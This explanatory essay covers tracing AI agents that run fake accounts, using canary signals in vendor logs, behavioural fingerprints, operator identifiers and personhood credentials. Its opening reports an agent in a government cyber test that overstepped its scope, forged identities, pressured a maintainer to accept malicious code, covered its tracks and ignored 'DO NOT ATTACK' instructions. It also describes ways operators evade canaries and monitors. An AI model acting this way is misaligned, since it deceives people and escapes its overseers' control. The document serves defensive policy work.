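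In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 instead tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

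AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the vendors' cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) describes the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty.

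Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and nobody was in a good position to disclose its accounts:

- AISI learned of them only on 28 July, up to three days after the unsanctioned activity began, when its security team noticed data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.
- GitHub, the site that hosted the project, could see the accounts but had no obvious way to connect them to AISI.
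- Anthropic would have had to recognise the behaviour in its customer's model calls. Its monitoring might well have missed it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's reasoning justified its actions.

That leaves the agent, which could have said what it was. An operator can instruct its agents to do so, but Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents don't always follow instructions. The researchers restarted the task in a simulation, using an edited summary of the agent's earlier work. When 16 edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3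 of 25 samples.

In 100 other simulated scenarios, six of eight models at least occasionally tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. These were all hacking exercises, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents that write reviews or comments would behave. Newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, which may explain part of their better results.

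A disclosure rule that covers only accounts an operator knowingly creates would have missed the fake identities, and so would California's law, because it requires an intent to mislead. A rule could reasonably require operators to log which accounts their agents open and to disclose those accounts once they find out about them. Similarly, AISI (2026) wants its test environments to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

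Some agents in the exercise also reused accounts that another agent had left behind, so a record of which agent opened an account may not show which agent wrote a given post. The operator, however, was the same throughout.

### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way for outsiders to trace such accounts. Chocron and colleagues use canaries, distinctive signals that someone plants in text the agent will read. The agent passes the text to its model, so the signal ends up in the vendor's logs next to a customer account. The protocol has four steps:

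1. An authorised party, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, plants the canary in a message or on a page that the agent will visit.
2. It notes when the agent read the text, then sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the model inputs of all sessions active in that window.
4. The vendor reviews any matching accounts. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or give the result to the authorised party for an investigation.

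A lexical canary is an exact sequence of tokens, such as the invented reference code RMA-7T4Q19. A random code of ten letters and digits has about 3.7 quadrillion possible values, so a chance match is practically impossible. But an operator can defeat the code by paraphrasing all text before the vendor's model reads it.

A semantic canary is a property of a text's meaning, style, function or structure, such as an angry tone or a page laid out like a shop catalogue, so it survives most paraphrasing. The vendor detects it with a classifier. Because each property is common, the authorised party secretly picks k of them from a longer list of n and plants them all. The vendor reports a match if at least m of the k appear in a session.

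The secret choice gives the vendor an advantage over an operator who knows the full list. Suppose each of 30 properties appears independently in 10% of ordinary conversations, the authorised party picks five, and a match requires three. Only about 0.9% of them would match. An operator who didn't know which five to look for would have to ignore every conversation containing any three of the 30, which is about 59% of ordinary conversations. To be certain of evading the search by rewriting, the operator would have to remove 28 of the 30 properties.

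### How often the search succeeds

Chocron and colleagues planted codes in conversations and in the server responses of hacking exercises. When nobody tried to evade detection, exact search found every one of these codes. On web pages, the main problem was that software often strips a page down before it reaches the model. When a language model did the stripping, codes in the eight most durable placements still reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time.

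The table shows results for semantic canaries with five planted properties. In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list and replaces each property it finds.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found, general paraphrasing | Found, targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
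| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In conversations, the setting closest to social media, a well-informed operator escaped detection about four times in five. Planting nine properties and requiring four of them for a match raised detection under targeted rewriting to 47%. With nine properties, the rewriting also degraded the messages, more than doubling their length and removing over a quarter of the names and numbers.

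The conversations were synthetic, and a small model wrote them. In the other two settings, the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the canaries look easier to detect.

Even a low false-match rate produces many suspects when many sessions are active. If 10,000 are active in the window, a rate of 1.5% would match about 150 by chance. A stricter test, with nine properties and a threshold of six, found 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of unmarked ones, or about 20 of the 10,000. If the authorised party repeated that test with a new selection of properties and the errors were independent, any given innocent session would have a 0.0004% chance of matching both times. Even if all 10,000 were active again, the expected number of innocent sessions matching both times would be 0.04. Requiring a match on both tests would catch about 62% of the agents.

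The independence assumption would fail for a business customer with thousands of simultaneous conversations, because a different conversation could match each time. Vendors should therefore adjust for how much each customer uses the model.

The computation a search requires depends on how many sessions were active at the time, not on the size of the whole archive. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 documents, exact search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching stored tokens was about twice as fast as searching characters. Semantic search requires more computation because a classifier has to examine every active session. Chocron and colleagues don't estimate what that would cost a large vendor.

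Vendors can search on a large scale, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts from its own tests, training and other internal work. A first pass checked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. Anthropic widened the search because an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had left out some relevant ones, including those from a fourth incident. A vendor can therefore miss a match if its search leaves out the relevant logs.

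### Using canaries on forty accounts

A canary in a public thread would also reach innocent people's sessions, because someone might paste the thread into a chatbot for a summary, or other agents might read it. A match therefore shows that a customer's model received the text, not that it wrote the suspicious post. A platform could avoid most of these false leads by showing the canary only to the suspicious account, such as in a private message.

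In the forty-account example, the platform could send a different code to each account. If one vendor customer received all forty codes, that would be strong evidence of a common operator, and it would distinguish the operator from the 5,000 other people who post through the same model. The vendor could report that the codes reached one customer without naming that customer, which would be enough for the platform to treat the accounts as a group.

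The method has several limits:

- **Models on the operator's own machines.** No vendor sees the calls, so there are no logs to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case.
- **Agents that don't read.** The planning commenters have to read other people's replies if they want to answer them. A program that only submits hotel reviews may never pass any text from the site to its model.
- **Several customer accounts.** An operator can divide its agents between vendors or register with one vendor under several names.
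- **Intermediaries.** If the operator uses a service that resells access to models, the vendor's customer is that service, and the search has to continue in the service's records.
- **Finished operations.** A canary has to be planted while the agent is active. It couldn't have traced the r/changemyview accounts after the moderators learned of them, because the experiment was already over.

The first limit is the most serious for sockpuppets. Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators depend on vendors for the most capable models. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. But writing a planning comment is much easier than carrying out a cyberattack, and TeleTwin's invented Telegram channels ran on an open-weight model.

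Sockpuppets can also ignore more of what they read than scam accounts can. To evade the stricter test completely, an operator who knew the list would have had to discard 84% of ordinary conversations. That would ruin a scam that depends on answering its victims, but an account that posts objections to a housing project could ignore most replies and still serve its purpose.

### Recognising browser agents by their clicks

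Platforms can also watch how an agent uses their pages, which requires no cooperation from vendors. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up information on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script recorded their clicks, scrolling, key presses and timing. All the models used the same harness, the software that lets a model operate a browser.

A classifier trained on these records identified most models with an F1 score above 0.70, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96. Timing was the most useful evidence. Random delays between actions made the classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed records largely restored its accuracy.

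A classifier trained on one harness performed close to chance on another, but training on both raised the average score to between 0.74 and 0.81. Recognising that a model was absent from the training data was also harder. ROC-AUC was above 0.60 for most such models but ranged from 0.38 to 0.84 in the examples that Lugoloobi and colleagues highlight.

These fingerprints identify a combination of model and harness, so a match, like a model-level link, doesn't identify the operator. An operator could also make half its accounts look unrelated to the rest by running them through a different harness. Agents that post through a platform's programming interface don't click on anything, so they leave no clicks to fingerprint.

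Lugoloobi and colleagues also assume that the site already knows its visitor is an agent. A fingerprint could then help the platform decide which vendor to send a canary to first. It could also help a malicious site choose an attack that works on the visitor's model, which is a reason for platforms not to publish the fingerprints they collect.

### Agent identifiers and operator registration

Tracing starts after somebody becomes suspicious. With an agent identifier, an agent could instead present a signed credential, linked to a record of its operator, when it opens an account. Victims would have someone to contact, and platforms could group an operator's accounts without comparing their writing.

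The identifier needn't reveal a name to the platform. The operator could hold a secret key and calculate

identifier = H(secret key, platform's name),

where H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The operator would have the same identifier for all its accounts on one platform and a different one on every other platform. The hotel reviewers and planning commenters would then be visibly connected, but two platforms couldn't combine their records to follow the operator around the internet. Only the organisation that issued the key would know the operator's name, and it would reveal it only through a legal process.

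This works only if an operator can't obtain forty keys. Moltbook's claim scheme had that weakness, because an owner could start again with another X account. Someone therefore has to register operators and check who they are, or a successful canary search might lead only to a false name. Vendors are the obvious choice because they already have customer accounts and payment details.

Registration has serious drawbacks. It could deter whistleblowers and hobbyists, exclude people without accepted identity documents, and create a database that thieves or governments might want. Chocron and colleagues say an advantage of their protocol is that ordinary operators don't have to register in advance or continuously reveal their identity.

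A threshold would reduce these burdens. A law could require verified registration only from operators whose agents run more than a few public accounts, which would exempt someone with a single labelled bot. An operator might evade the threshold by recruiting other people to register, but each recruit would be a potential witness and would risk sharing the liability.

The harder problem is that a dishonest operator, or an agent acting on its own like the one in AISI's exercise, can open an account without presenting an identifier, and the account then looks to the platform like a person's. Identifiers for agents are therefore much more useful if anyone holding an account without one has to show that they are a person.

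### Credentials that prove a person is present

Platforms have traditionally used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, but these no longer provide much protection. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six internet services and defeated four CAPTCHAs in the process.

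An issuer outside the website, such as a government office or a bank, grants a personhood credential after confirming that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one from that issuer. The person's device then stores a secret key. When the person opens an account, the device calculates a site-specific number in the same way as for agent identifiers. It also provides a zero-knowledge proof that the number comes from a valid credential, without revealing which one. The site can count the accounts that use the number but doesn't learn the person's name. With a suitable design, even the issuer and the site together couldn't work out the name.

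A personhood credential can limit how many accounts one person opens, which Reddit's human checks can't do, but neither proves who wrote the posts.

People can also sell or lend their credentials. Fewer would do so if they lost access to their own accounts when the platform discovered the abuse, but those who rarely use the platform would have little to lose. Poor people might face the most pressure to sell, and it would be unfair if they then bore most of the penalties.

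Relying on a single issuer creates another problem, since anyone it refused or later excluded could lose access to many sites. It would also exclude people who can't meet its requirements, such as refugees without documents or people who won't provide a biometric scan. Several issuers with different requirements would help. But if one person could get a credential from each of five issuers, and a site allowed three accounts per credential, that person could open fifteen accounts, and three people would be enough for the forty accounts.

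Issuers could prevent this by comparing lists of recipients, but that would recreate the central database that the design is supposed to avoid. A site could instead accept somewhat weaker limits and require credentials only for activities where the number of participants matters, such as voting on posts or rating hotels. People could still read and comment without a credential. The planning commenters could therefore still post, but they would have more trouble pushing their comments to the top of the page.

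### Vendor logs and the misuse of tracing requests

Canary tracing requires vendors to keep a record of each call's input, output, time, session and account. A law could require these records, but they would include medical questions, business secrets and private drafts from millions of customers who have nothing to do with sockpuppets.

A vendor would need to keep logs only long enough for an investigator's request to arrive, perhaps a few days, because the investigator plants the canary and knows roughly when the agent read it. The vendor could then preserve the matching session and delete the rest on schedule. Vendors that promise some customers not to store their text would need an exception or another method, such as a coded index of short word sequences, which would allow exact searches without storing readable conversations. The index would need the same protection as the logs, because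 anyone who could query it could test whether a customer had submitted a particular phrase.

A tracing system could also become a surveillance tool. A government could plant a code in a dissident forum and ask vendors which customers had pasted text containing it into a chatbot. A company could do the same with a leaked document to find the employee who gave it to a journalist. Neither would need anybody's conversations, because the account name alone would be damaging.

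Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate basis, limit how many each can make, and record them for audit. The vendor would run the search itself and wouldn't show the requester unrelated conversations. Someone would review each match through the vendor's abuse or legal process before anyone acted on it. These safeguards would prevent casual misuse but offer less protection in a country where the police can authorise themselves. A vendor could reduce that risk by requiring a court order before it names anyone, and by telling platforms only whether several accounts belong to the same customer.

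An operator whose agent receives a reference code could also try to implicate other people by sending the same code to their agents during the time window, so that their accounts with the vendor match too. The vendor could partly protect them by checking whether a matching session also produced the suspicious account's post, but that check fails if the operator rewrites the model's output before posting it. The vendor should therefore notify suspected customers and let them respond before cutting off their access, unless early notice would lead them to destroy evidence.

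The protocol also depends on vendors searching honestly, although they may not want to report a valuable customer. Sometimes the vendor is also the operator, as when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 during OpenAI's own evaluation. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in its evaluation. Chocron and colleagues report that the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. An independent auditor could test a vendor by running its own agents under ordinary customer accounts, planting canaries for them and checking whether the vendor found the right accounts. Regular tests would also measure how often the vendor accuses the wrong customer.
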